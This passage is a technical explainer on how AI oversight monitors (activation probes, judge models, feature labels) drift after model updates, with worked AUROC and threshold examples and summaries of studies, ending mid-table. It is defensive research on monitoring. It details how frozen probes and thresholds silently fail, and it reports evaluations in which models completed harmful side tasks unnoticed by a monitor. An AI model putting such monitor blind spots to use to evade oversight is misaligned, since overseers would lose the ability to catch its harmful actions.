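# Instrument drift in AI oversight: how probes, judge models and feature labels change meaning, and how to detect it

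## What a learned monitor measures, and how its reading can change

A learned monitor is a trained component whose output people use to oversee an AI system. Companies that run large language models need such monitors because no staff could read all the traffic. The monitor gives each conversation, or each step of an AI agent's work, a score, and a person or an automatic rule acts on that score. The monitor is therefore a measuring instrument, and what its score means can change while it is in use. This is called instrument drift. It can be gradual or sudden, and it comes from a change in the monitor or in the model whose internal states it reads.

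### Probes, judges and feature labels

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these vectors and returns a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to catch prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and the simplest design in their comparison shows how little a probe contains. It multiplies the activation vector $a_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens in a prompt by a fixed weight vector $w$ and averages the results:

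$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top a_j$$

A logistic function $\sigma$ then maps $f + b$, where $b$ is a constant, to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and a company can run one on all traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage defence. A probe screens all traffic and flags anything that appears cyber-related. A separate language-model classifier then examines the flagged traffic, and the two outputs together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

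A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's outputs. It takes a transcript and scoring instructions and returns a rating, often with a written reason. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls a language model that screens live traffic in this way a "text monitor". Anthropic uses a judge in the behavioural audit it runs on each new model. An investigator model takes the new model through about 4,100 sessions, from routine use to attempted misuse, and the judge rates the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. For this card the judge was Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model of the same family.

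A feature label is a short description of what a direction in a model's activations responds to. The direction usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large dictionary. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which one direction is most active and writes down what they have in common. The label might be "evaluation awareness" for text in which the model represents itself as under test. The autoencoder can then take a new activation vector and give the direction's strength, which is reported under that label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers use features for oversight by finding those active in transcripts with worrying behaviour, then running them as probes over other transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a secondary summary of the company's documentation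 for an earlier model, mentions an automated pipeline that flags training transcripts by feature activations at the 99th percentile.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor flags every case that scores at or above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a monitor scores ten cases, five of them harmful, and the threshold is 0.70.

| Case | Truth | Score | Flag at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
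| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.90 | yes |
| C | harmful | 0.80 | yes |
| D | benign | 0.75 | yes |
| E | harmful | 0.70 | yes |
| F | benign | 0.55 | no |
| G | harmful | 0.50 | no |
| H | benign | 0.40 | no |
| I | benign | 0.30 | no |
| J | benign | 0.15 | no |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here four of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point. A threshold of 0.80 would change the true-positive rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0%, while a threshold of 0.50 would change them to 100% and 40%.

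Deployed monitors need far lower false-positive rates than this, because almost all traffic is benign. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes with a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. At that rate, a million benign prompts produce 10,000 false alarms, and a rise to 2% would double the number.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. It does not depend on a threshold. The table has 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign case, and the harmful case scores higher in 22 of them. The exceptions are D above E, D above G, and F above G. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

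If every score drops by 0.15, the order of the cases stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.88. But only A and B now reach 0.70, so the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 40%. Shire and Kim point out that AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a team that checks a monitor by AUROC alone can miss a change in how often it raises a flag.

### What belongs to the instrument

It helps to write a monitor's reading as

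$$s = f_v(x)$$

where $x$ is the case and $v$ is the version of the instrument. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, treat judge models this way, as measurement functions that change when their weights change. The notation is only useful if $v$ includes everything that can alter the score of a fixed case. For a judge that means its weights, its scoring prompt, the numerical format of its weights and the settings with which it generates text.

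For a probe, $v$ is larger than it looks. The probe itself is only $w$ and $b$, a few thousand numbers that can sit untouched in a file for years. Its input, however, comes from the monitored model. If $\theta$ stands for that model's weights and $\phi_\theta(x)$ for the activations they produce on the text $x$, the full reading is

$$s = \sigma(w^\top \phi_\theta(x) + b)$$

and $\theta$ belongs to $v$ as much as $w$ does. An update to the monitored system is also an update to the instrument. Take a toy model with only two activations per text and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. Some harmful prompt produces the activations (1.0, 0.5), so $w^\top\phi$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The company then fine-tunes the model, and the same prompt now produces (0.8, 1.1). The sum is 0.5 and the score 0.62. With a threshold of 0.70, the probe flagged the prompt before the update and passes it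 afterwards, although nobody has touched the prompt, the probe or the threshold.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, benchmarks this setup, a frozen probe on a changed model. Fine-tuning often degraded the probe, while quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) rarely did. Duan also notes that a monitor that reads text transfers more easily between models but has no access to internal states before the model produces output. A probe can read those states, but it is tied to one particular set of weights.

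A labelled feature has the same tie, and its $v$ also contains the autoencoder and the label. People use the label to interpret $s$, but it plays no part in calculating $s$, so it can become wrong while the calculation stays correct.

A judge usually isn't tied to the monitored system in this way, because the two are separate models, but developers sometimes use one model in both roles. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic had each model under test judge whether its own attacks used the intended flaw. Testing a new model therefore also changed the judge.

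### Three causes of a changed score

Suppose a monitored system $m$ answers a request $q$ with $m(q)$, and a judge scores the pair. The reading is $f_v(q, m(q))$, and it can change for three reasons. The requests may change while the monitor stays the same, which is called input drift. The system may answer the same requests differently, which is the change oversight is meant to catch. Or $v$ may change, which changes the score even though the requests and answers have stayed the same.

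The average score does not distinguish between these. Suppose a judge rates answer quality from 0 to 1. In the first week, 80% of the questions are easy, with a mean score of 0.90, and 20% are hard, with a mean of 0.50, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. In the second week it falls to 0.74, which any of the last three rows below would produce.

| | Share of easy questions | Mean, easy | Mean, hard | Average |
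|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Week 2, new cases | 60% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Week 2, changed system | 80% | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Week 2, changed judge | 80% | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Splitting the average by difficulty reveals the input drift, because the two means are unchanged and only the mix is different. The split can't show whether the product got worse by 0.08 or the judge got harsher by 0.08, because the rows for those two explanations are identical. The average can also stay flat when both the product and the judge change. If the product got worse by 0.08 and the judge became more lenient by the same amount, the dashboard would show 0.82 in both weeks.

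*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitoring setup in which a judge scores a product's interactions, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and the system pages an on-call team when the mean drops. Everyone involved assumes that the judge's standard stays the same. If it changes, the team may roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real regression as "just the judge".

Chance can also change a score. A language model's answers vary from run to run and the judge makes errors, so two runs on an unchanged system can produce different scores (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). Looking for a cause makes sense only if the difference is larger than this noise.

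A probe reads a model's activations, so updating the model changes the instrument along with the system it monitors. How much this matters depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack is a fact about the prompt, so if the same prompt scores differently after an update, the instrument has changed. "Evaluation awareness", however, is a fact about the model. An update might make the model more aware of tests, or it might only rotate the model's activations so that the old direction responds to something else. Re-scoring the same prompts cannot show which happened, so evidence other than the score is needed, such as the model's behaviour.

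Developers already face this problem. Anthropic recently moved its main offline monitor, which reviews internal traffic after the fact, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8. The company also measures how often a model, when instructed to do so, completes a harmful side task without the monitor noticing. The older Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts against the old monitor, and Mythos 5.1, running without extended reasoning, succeeded in 22% against the new one. This comparison helps show whether oversight as a whole has weakened, but not how much of the difference comes from a stealthier model, since the monitor changed too. A second comparison addresses this by testing every model against the Opus 4.8 monitor, and there Mythos 5.1 had the highest rate of any model the company had released. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 seemed slightly more prone to distort a user's intent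 when instructing other agents, but the company had changed its mitigations and those agents' instructions, and says this may account for the difference.

### Why nothing crashes

A drifted monitor is harder to deal with than a broken one because it still produces output in the expected format. If the new model had longer activation vectors than the old one, multiplying them by $w$ would fail, and an engineer would know within minutes. A fine-tuned or quantized model has vectors of the same length, so the multiplication still works and the logistic function still returns a number between 0 and 1. A judge told to answer on a fixed scale will still do so after a version change. A feature label is a stored string, so the software prints it next to the new activation as it did next to the old one.

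Zhang and Yang describe a case in which a newer version of the model Mistral-Small took over as judge of research proposals and gave 93% of them the same score. Yet in an audit of 252 calls, every response parsed, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal.

Ordinary software monitoring tools that watch only for errors and slow responses miss quiet changes in hosted models, as *AI Assurance* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers who used GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface reported that it followed instructions differently, although no update had been announced. Forum posts revealed the change after roughly 168 hours, and no production alert had fired. That example involved a product's model, but a judge that runs on a hosted model is exposed to the same kind of change.

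Drift toward flagging too much is easier to notice, because the people the monitor blocks complain. When a monitor starts to flag too little, the harmful conversations it misses sit in the logs among all the other unflagged ones. In either case, as Shire and Kim observe, the deployer still believes that the control flags 1% of benign prompts.

The score carries no evidence about the state of the instrument, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Measurement science has long had terms for this. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as relating an instrument's indications to known values from measurement standards, then using that relation to turn later indications into results. A *reference measurement standard* is the one an organisation designates for calibrating its other standards, such as a 1 kg mass. *Instrumental drift* is a continuous or incremental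 change in indication over time that comes from the instrument and is unrelated to any change in the quantity measured. Learned monitors more often change in a single jump, on the day of an update. Their nearest equivalent to the 1 kg mass is a reference set of fixed cases with fixed labels, which the current monitor scores repeatedly.

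## Activation probes after the model is updated

Updating a model shifts the activations that a frozen probe reads. Whether the shift matters depends on its direction.

### Fitting a probe

The developer first runs a few hundred labelled texts through the model and records the activations at one chosen layer. This gives a vector for every token, which must be reduced to one vector per text for the probe. Duan kept only the vector at the last token of the prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the vectors at the last eight tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each text's vector typically contains around 3,600 numbers.

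Some of these coordinates have much larger values than others. The developer therefore standardises them, subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then finds the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the standardised activation of text $i$, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful text and $-1$ for a benign one. The first term is small when harmful texts get high scores and benign texts get low ones. The second keeps the weights from growing too large.

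The finished probe consists of $w$, $b$ and the stored means and standard deviations, all computed from the old model's activations. Its raw score for a new text is $w^\top x+b$. The points where $w^\top x+b=0$ form a flat boundary in activation space, and the score is the signed distance from that boundary multiplied by the length of $w$. A text's activations can shift any distance parallel to the boundary without changing its score.

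### What an update does to the score

If an update changes a text's activation from $x$ to $x+\Delta(x)$, the frozen probe's raw score changes by $w^\top\Delta(x)$, so only the component of $\Delta(x)$ along $w$ affects the score. The ranking of texts by score stays the same if this component is equal for every text, but it can change if some texts shift further along $w$ than others.

In a simple example, six texts have activations with only two coordinates. The first coordinate separates harmful texts from benign ones. The second varies more and tracks something unrelated, such as text length. The probe has learned $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, so its score is the first coordinate. An update to the model then rotates every activation by about 37°, which turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0.8x_1-0.6x_2,\;0.6x_1+0.8x_2)$.

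| Text | Before | Old probe, before | After | Old probe, after | New probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | (−1.0, 3.0) | −1.0 | 1 |
| Harmful 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Harmful 3 | (1, −3) | 1 | (2.6, −1.8) | 2.6 | 1 |
| Benign 1 | (−1, 3) | −1 | (−2.6, 1.8) | −2.6 | −1 |
| Benign 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −1 |
| Benign 3 | (−1, −3) | −1 | (1.0, −3.0) | 1.0 | −1 |

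Before the update, the old probe ranks every harmful text above every benign one, so its AUROC is 1. After the update, it ranks the harmful text higher in six of the nine harmful-benign pairs, so its AUROC is 0.67. With the threshold at zero, it fails to flag the first harmful text and wrongly flags the third benign one. The two classes are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with $w=(0.8,0.6)$ recovers the original scores exactly.

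The damage comes from the second coordinate, because the rotation carries variation in length into the direction that the old probe measures. If length varied less, the same rotation would have done much less harm. Tsatsos considers two equal, round Gaussian clouds whose means lie $d'$ standard deviations apart. Their AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A rotation by $\theta$ shrinks $d'$ to $d'\cos\theta$. A probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.92 has a $d'$ of about 1.99. After a rotation of 37°, $d'$ is 1.59 and the AUROC is still 0.87.

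A different update could set the first coordinate to zero for every text. The first harmful text and the first benign text would then both be at (0, 3), the second pair at (0, 0) and the third at (0, −3). Any probe, old or new, would give both texts in a pair the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

The rotation is a case of drift in the readout direction: the signal is still there, but along a different line. Setting the coordinate to zero is erasure. A fall in the frozen probe's AUROC is compatible with either. To find out which has happened, the developer fits a fresh probe to the updated model's activations and tests it on held-out texts. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the share of the loss that refitting wins back is

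$$\frac{A_{\text{refitted}}-A_{\text{frozen}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

A value near 1 suggests drift. A value near 0 means that a linear probe can no longer detect the signal, though a more complex classifier might. The distinction matters because realignment can undo drift but cannot restore a signal that the activations no longer carry.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan ran the broadest test of frozen probes, using four monitors trained on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One monitor separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another looked for personal information such as names and addresses. A third, the "refusal-compliance" monitor, used the XSTest prompt set to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The fourth separated high-stakes situations from low-stakes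 ones in synthetic templates, and Duan treats it more as a diagnostic than as a realistic monitor.

Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Three of the seven used separate adapters, one trained for general instruction following, one for refusing unsafe requests, and one for removing personal information from text. Three more merged these same adapters permanently into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a model already quantized to four bits.

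Duan fitted probes for each monitor at six layers with five seeds, each seed using a different 85% of the training texts. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and seed is a cell. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which 2,520 ran. The other 360 are Gemma cells for which no public quantized version existed.

Each cell compares the performance of the same frozen probe on the same held-out texts before and after the update. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counts as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counts as an operational failure. Probes needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update to be eligible, and all of them met this threshold. Duan set these cut-offs before the full run.

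| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning barely depends on the cut-off for a big drop. Duan varied the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, and the share of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The suggested explanation is that quantization methods aim to preserve the model's outputs and so tend to preserve its activations, while fine-tuning has no such aim. This is an interpretation, because the benchmark does not trace which directions moved.

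Merging an adapter made almost no difference. The sets of cells that LoRA and merged LoRA broke overlapped by 98%, so the breakage comes from the change in weights, regardless of how the company serves them. QLoRA's worse result in the table is not directly comparable, because it comes from a single adapter that taught refusal, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different purposes.

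*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in a smaller test on the Qwen2.5 family. Quantization moved mean AUROC by less than half a percentage point on the 7-billion-parameter model, while fine-tuning for refusal made ordinary probes clearly stale. Quantization did more harm to a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly at a single layer, so a quick check is still worthwhile after quantizing a model.

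The subject of the monitor mattered as well.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages average over all twelve updates, including the quantized ones, which had little effect, so fine-tuning alone looks worse. Quantization produced only 16 big drops in the whole benchmark, so at least 344 of the privacy monitor's 360 big drops came from fine-tuning, which is 82% of its 420 fine-tuned cells. The same calculation gives between 8% and 12% for refusal-compliance.

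The failure column partly reflects the probes' starting scores. A typical privacy probe had to lose only 0.15 to fall below 0.70, while a typical refusal probe would have had to lose 0.29. Duan also points out that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained the models' handling of personal data, which may have disturbed what the privacy probe reads. This can't be the main reason, because even if every cell in those two conditions showed a big drop, so did at least 224 of the 300 cells in the other five. Duan's other suggestion, which nobody has tested directly, is that the presence of a specific name or number is a fine detail, encoded in low-variance directions that training easily displaces.

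AUROC also understates the loss at the low false-positive rates where deployed monitors operate. The harmfulness monitor's median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it could catch at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

The 2,520 cells are not independent. They share models, layers and test texts, the five seeds use largely the same training texts, and the merged adapters repeat the unmerged ones. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells in the main grid come from eight adapters, four on each model. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the rate of big drops under LoRA, roughly 40% to 47%, is too narrow because it treats the cells as independent. Training the refusal adapter with three different seeds gave median changes within 0.024 of each other, which slightly eases the concern about having so few adapters. On these two models, the difference between LoRA and quantization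 is too large for these problems to overturn. A company that fine-tunes another model should not expect the same 43% rate of big drops.

### Has the signal moved or gone?

Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to 0.948. So in at least half of the cells, a linear probe could still read almost all of the signal in the fine-tuned model. Realignment without any labels also worked well. This is good evidence that drift is the usual outcome, but 42 cells is a small sample, and the median gives little information about the worst ones. The main results also come from probes that read the prompt. In a separate check of 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt, so a monitor of outputs may be more fragile than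 the main results suggest.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, produced both drift and erasure in small models. The drift appeared in eight-layer models trained on template stories that varied in name, place and object. In each of three runs, probes for these details fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The models still encoded the details, since a linear map with an offset, fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes completely. A pure rotation restored only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching and skewing along 16 to 64 directions, so real drift is more complex than the two-dimensional example.

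Erasure occurred in the same small models under an unusual training objective, which pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of it from a text description. This removed information that the description left out. Both old and newly trained probes lost accuracy, but the models predicted text as well as before, so a developer who checked only general performance would have missed the problem.

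Ordinary training can also erase a signal, at least an artificial one. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with extra components that made 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations, then continued training without those components. Fresh probes for the chosen words had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 at the start, 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000, close to the level of a model never trained with those components. Probes for other words stayed at about 0.80 throughout, so the continued training removed what the components had added and left the model's own signals intact. Each condition was run only once. The result suggests that fine-tuning can undo training meant to make a model easy to monitor, but it is weaker evidence about signals that a model develops by itself.

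In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), refitting a probe recovered about half of the accuracy lost during reinforcement learning. The prompts list several pairs of items, add distracting text and then ask for the partner of one item, which the probe tries to read from the activations. As a model trained on coding tasks, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The remaining loss might mean that training erased some of the information, but the paper does not separate loss of information from change in geometry, and a further analysis of code-reward training found no clear trend in the refitted probes. The probe was also not a safety monitor, so the result mainly shows that refitting does not guarantee near-complete recovery.

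When developers use a probe's score as a training signal, probes refitted during training can point up to about 90° away from the original even though the property stays readable, according to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

### Large updates that leave the probe working

Tsatsos found that heavier training did not do more damage, contrary to what one might expect from Duan's numbers. For each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos fitted a probe for unsafe requests. Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the same base. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek's stronger model R1.

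In these successors, the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes performed about as well as before. Their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, a second prompt set not used in fitting. The choice of layer doesn't explain this result. Tsatsos also checked every layer with a simpler probe, whose direction is the difference between the two class averages, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.030.

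The angle of rotation did not predict how much the probes' performance changed. The four largest rotations came with changes of about 0.01 or less in either direction. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a fresh probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the $\cos\theta$ rule predicts. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that $w$ is not sensitive to, though this pattern is tentative because there were only four model families. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so distillation seems to rotate the activations in general rather than safety directions specifically.

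The experiment has only 450 XSTest prompts, and the uncertainty intervals for two of the distilled models include losses as large as 0.045 and 0.034, so a loss close to Duan's cut-off for a big drop is possible for those models. But Shire and Kim also found little change in ranking across 16 public updates. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058, even where the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold changed a lot.

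Small adapters broke many of Duan's probes, but distillation broke none of Tsatsos's, so the amount of training can't fully explain which probes break. What a probe monitors may also matter. Tsatsos used XSTest, which is also the source of Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, the steadiest of the four, and tested nothing like Duan's fragile privacy monitor. Shire and Kim mention work by Das and Fioretto on privacy guardrails, in which probes from Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of its chat version. The refusal fine-tuning in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* is evidence against this explanation, because it made probes stale on XSTest itself.

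Other differences might matter just as much. Two of Duan's three adapters had a narrow purpose, close to the subject of one of the monitors. Duan also used prompts in chat format and read activations at a single token, while Tsatsos used raw text and averaged activations over eight tokens. None of these experiments varied these factors separately, so for now the only way to learn whether a probe still works after an update is to test it.

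### A collapse under simulated noise

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the last-token activations of small Qwen models, with each activation vector scaled to length 1. Instead of updating the models, they imitated updates by adding random noise to the test vectors and rescaling them to length 1. When they ran the frozen classifier on these vectors, its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance. Its mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73.

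The abstract describes the disturbance as a turn of about 1°, which would make probes astonishingly fragile. The formula in the appendix gives a much larger one. For an original vector $z$ it reads

$$z'=\frac{z+\varepsilon}{\lVert z+\varepsilon\rVert},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I_d)$$

so $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The smaller model's vectors have $d=896$ coordinates, and the noise vector as a whole has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For $\sigma=0.02$ that is 0.02 × 29.9 = 0.60, or 60% of the length of the original vector. In so many dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the turn is about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31°. A turn of 1° would require the whole noise vector to have a length of 0.02.

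| $\sigma$ | Turn if $\sigma$ applies to each coordinate | Turn if $\sigma$ is the length of the whole vector | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | less than 5% lower |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | near chance |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 0.50 |

Sahoo and colleagues also tried a variant that adds the same fixed vector to every text, so that $\sigma$ does equal the length of the whole disturbance. They report that the AUROC again fell to near chance at the largest magnitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Adding one vector to every text changes every score by nearly the same amount, so the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, should barely change.

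A turn of 31° is plausible for a real update. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that distillation turned the activations of individual prompts by between 16° and 38° on average, depending on the model. The probes in that run kept working because an update changes one set of weights that processes every text, so similar texts tend to move in similar ways. The Gaussian noise disturbs even nearly identical comments in unrelated ways, so the difference between toxic and harmless comments disappears, and no rotation or other fixed map can restore it. The experiment is closer to erasure than to the drift that Duan observed after fine-tuning, and developers cannot use it to estimate how often real updates break a probe. The appendix cautions that real updates may behave differently and lists their size as an open question.

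The finding about confidence is more likely to carry over. The noisy classifier made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on how far a score is from the boundary, on either side, and a disturbance can push a text far across the boundary. The rotation in the two-dimensional example does the same. If the logistic function turns the six scores into probabilities, mean confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.78 while AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67.

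## Why a frozen alarm threshold fails even when ranking survives

After a model update, a probe can still rank harmful texts above benign ones but raise the wrong number of alarms, because its fixed threshold was chosen using the old model's scores.

Shire and Kim set the threshold by scoring benign prompts that the probe has not seen and taking the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is roughly the tenth-highest score. Their method uses no harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Both methods produce a threshold on the old model's score scale.

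### What a shift does to each measure

Suppose the benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The threshold used to lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and now lies only

$$\frac{2.33-0.5}{1.1}=1.66$$

above it. About 4.8% of benign prompts reach it. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 1.7%.

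Suppose the harmful scores had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the update also multiplied each of them by 1.1 and added 0.5. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983, but detection at the threshold rises from 75% to 91%. If the update instead multiplies every score by 0.9 and subtracts 0.5, AUROC is still 0.983, but the false-positive rate drops to 0.08% and detection to 44%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUROC is unaffected by any transformation that preserves the order of the scores.

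The size of the error also depends on how strict the threshold is. The table shows this for four thresholds after the first update, which changed the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1.

| Intended false-positive rate | Threshold | Rate after the update | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 15% | 3 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.9% | 9 |

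This matters for a company that uses one score to trigger several actions. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes security detectors at Cisco whose scores change with every retraining, which breaks the systems that depend on them. One score there might trigger blocking at a 0.1% false-positive rate, an alert at 1% and escalation at 10%. The update in the table would affect the blocking rule most.

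Even when an update changes the order of some scores, AUROC may hardly change. As Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues note in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), it averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates too high for anyone to run a monitor at. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC but only modest detection, even before an update. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports two monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 that caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to catch when their thresholds were set in advance for a 5% false-positive rate.

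Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, damaged a monitor's scores in two ways. Shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged to machine precision, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above chance. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for object detectors that use laser scanners. Varshney's cases are artificial, so they show which kinds of damage AUROC can detect but not how often real updates shift the scores.

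### Eighteen tests on public updates

Shire and Kim measured this on real model updates. They trained linear probes on open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and froze each probe together with its 1% threshold. Then they replaced the underlying model with a public successor and scored the same test prompts again. Their main results cover 18 cells, each of which is one update tested on one set of prompts, at the layer where the probe had ranked prompts best before the update. The cells come from 16 updates, two of which appear with both prompt sets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

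For each cell, they divided the false-positive rate after the update by the rate before it. If the rate at least doubles, the monitor *fails closed*, flagging benign prompts that it used to pass. If the rate falls to half or less, the monitor *fails open*, meaning it is more permissive than its owner intended. In the table, "Instruct" marks a developer's instruction-following version of a model, and detection is the share of harmful prompts that score at or above the frozen threshold.

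| Update | Prompts | False-positive rate, multiple | Detection before | Detection after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 0.396 | 0.791 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 0.713 | 0.894 | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 0.413 | 0.681 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B to Instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 0.420 | 0.541 | +0.005 |
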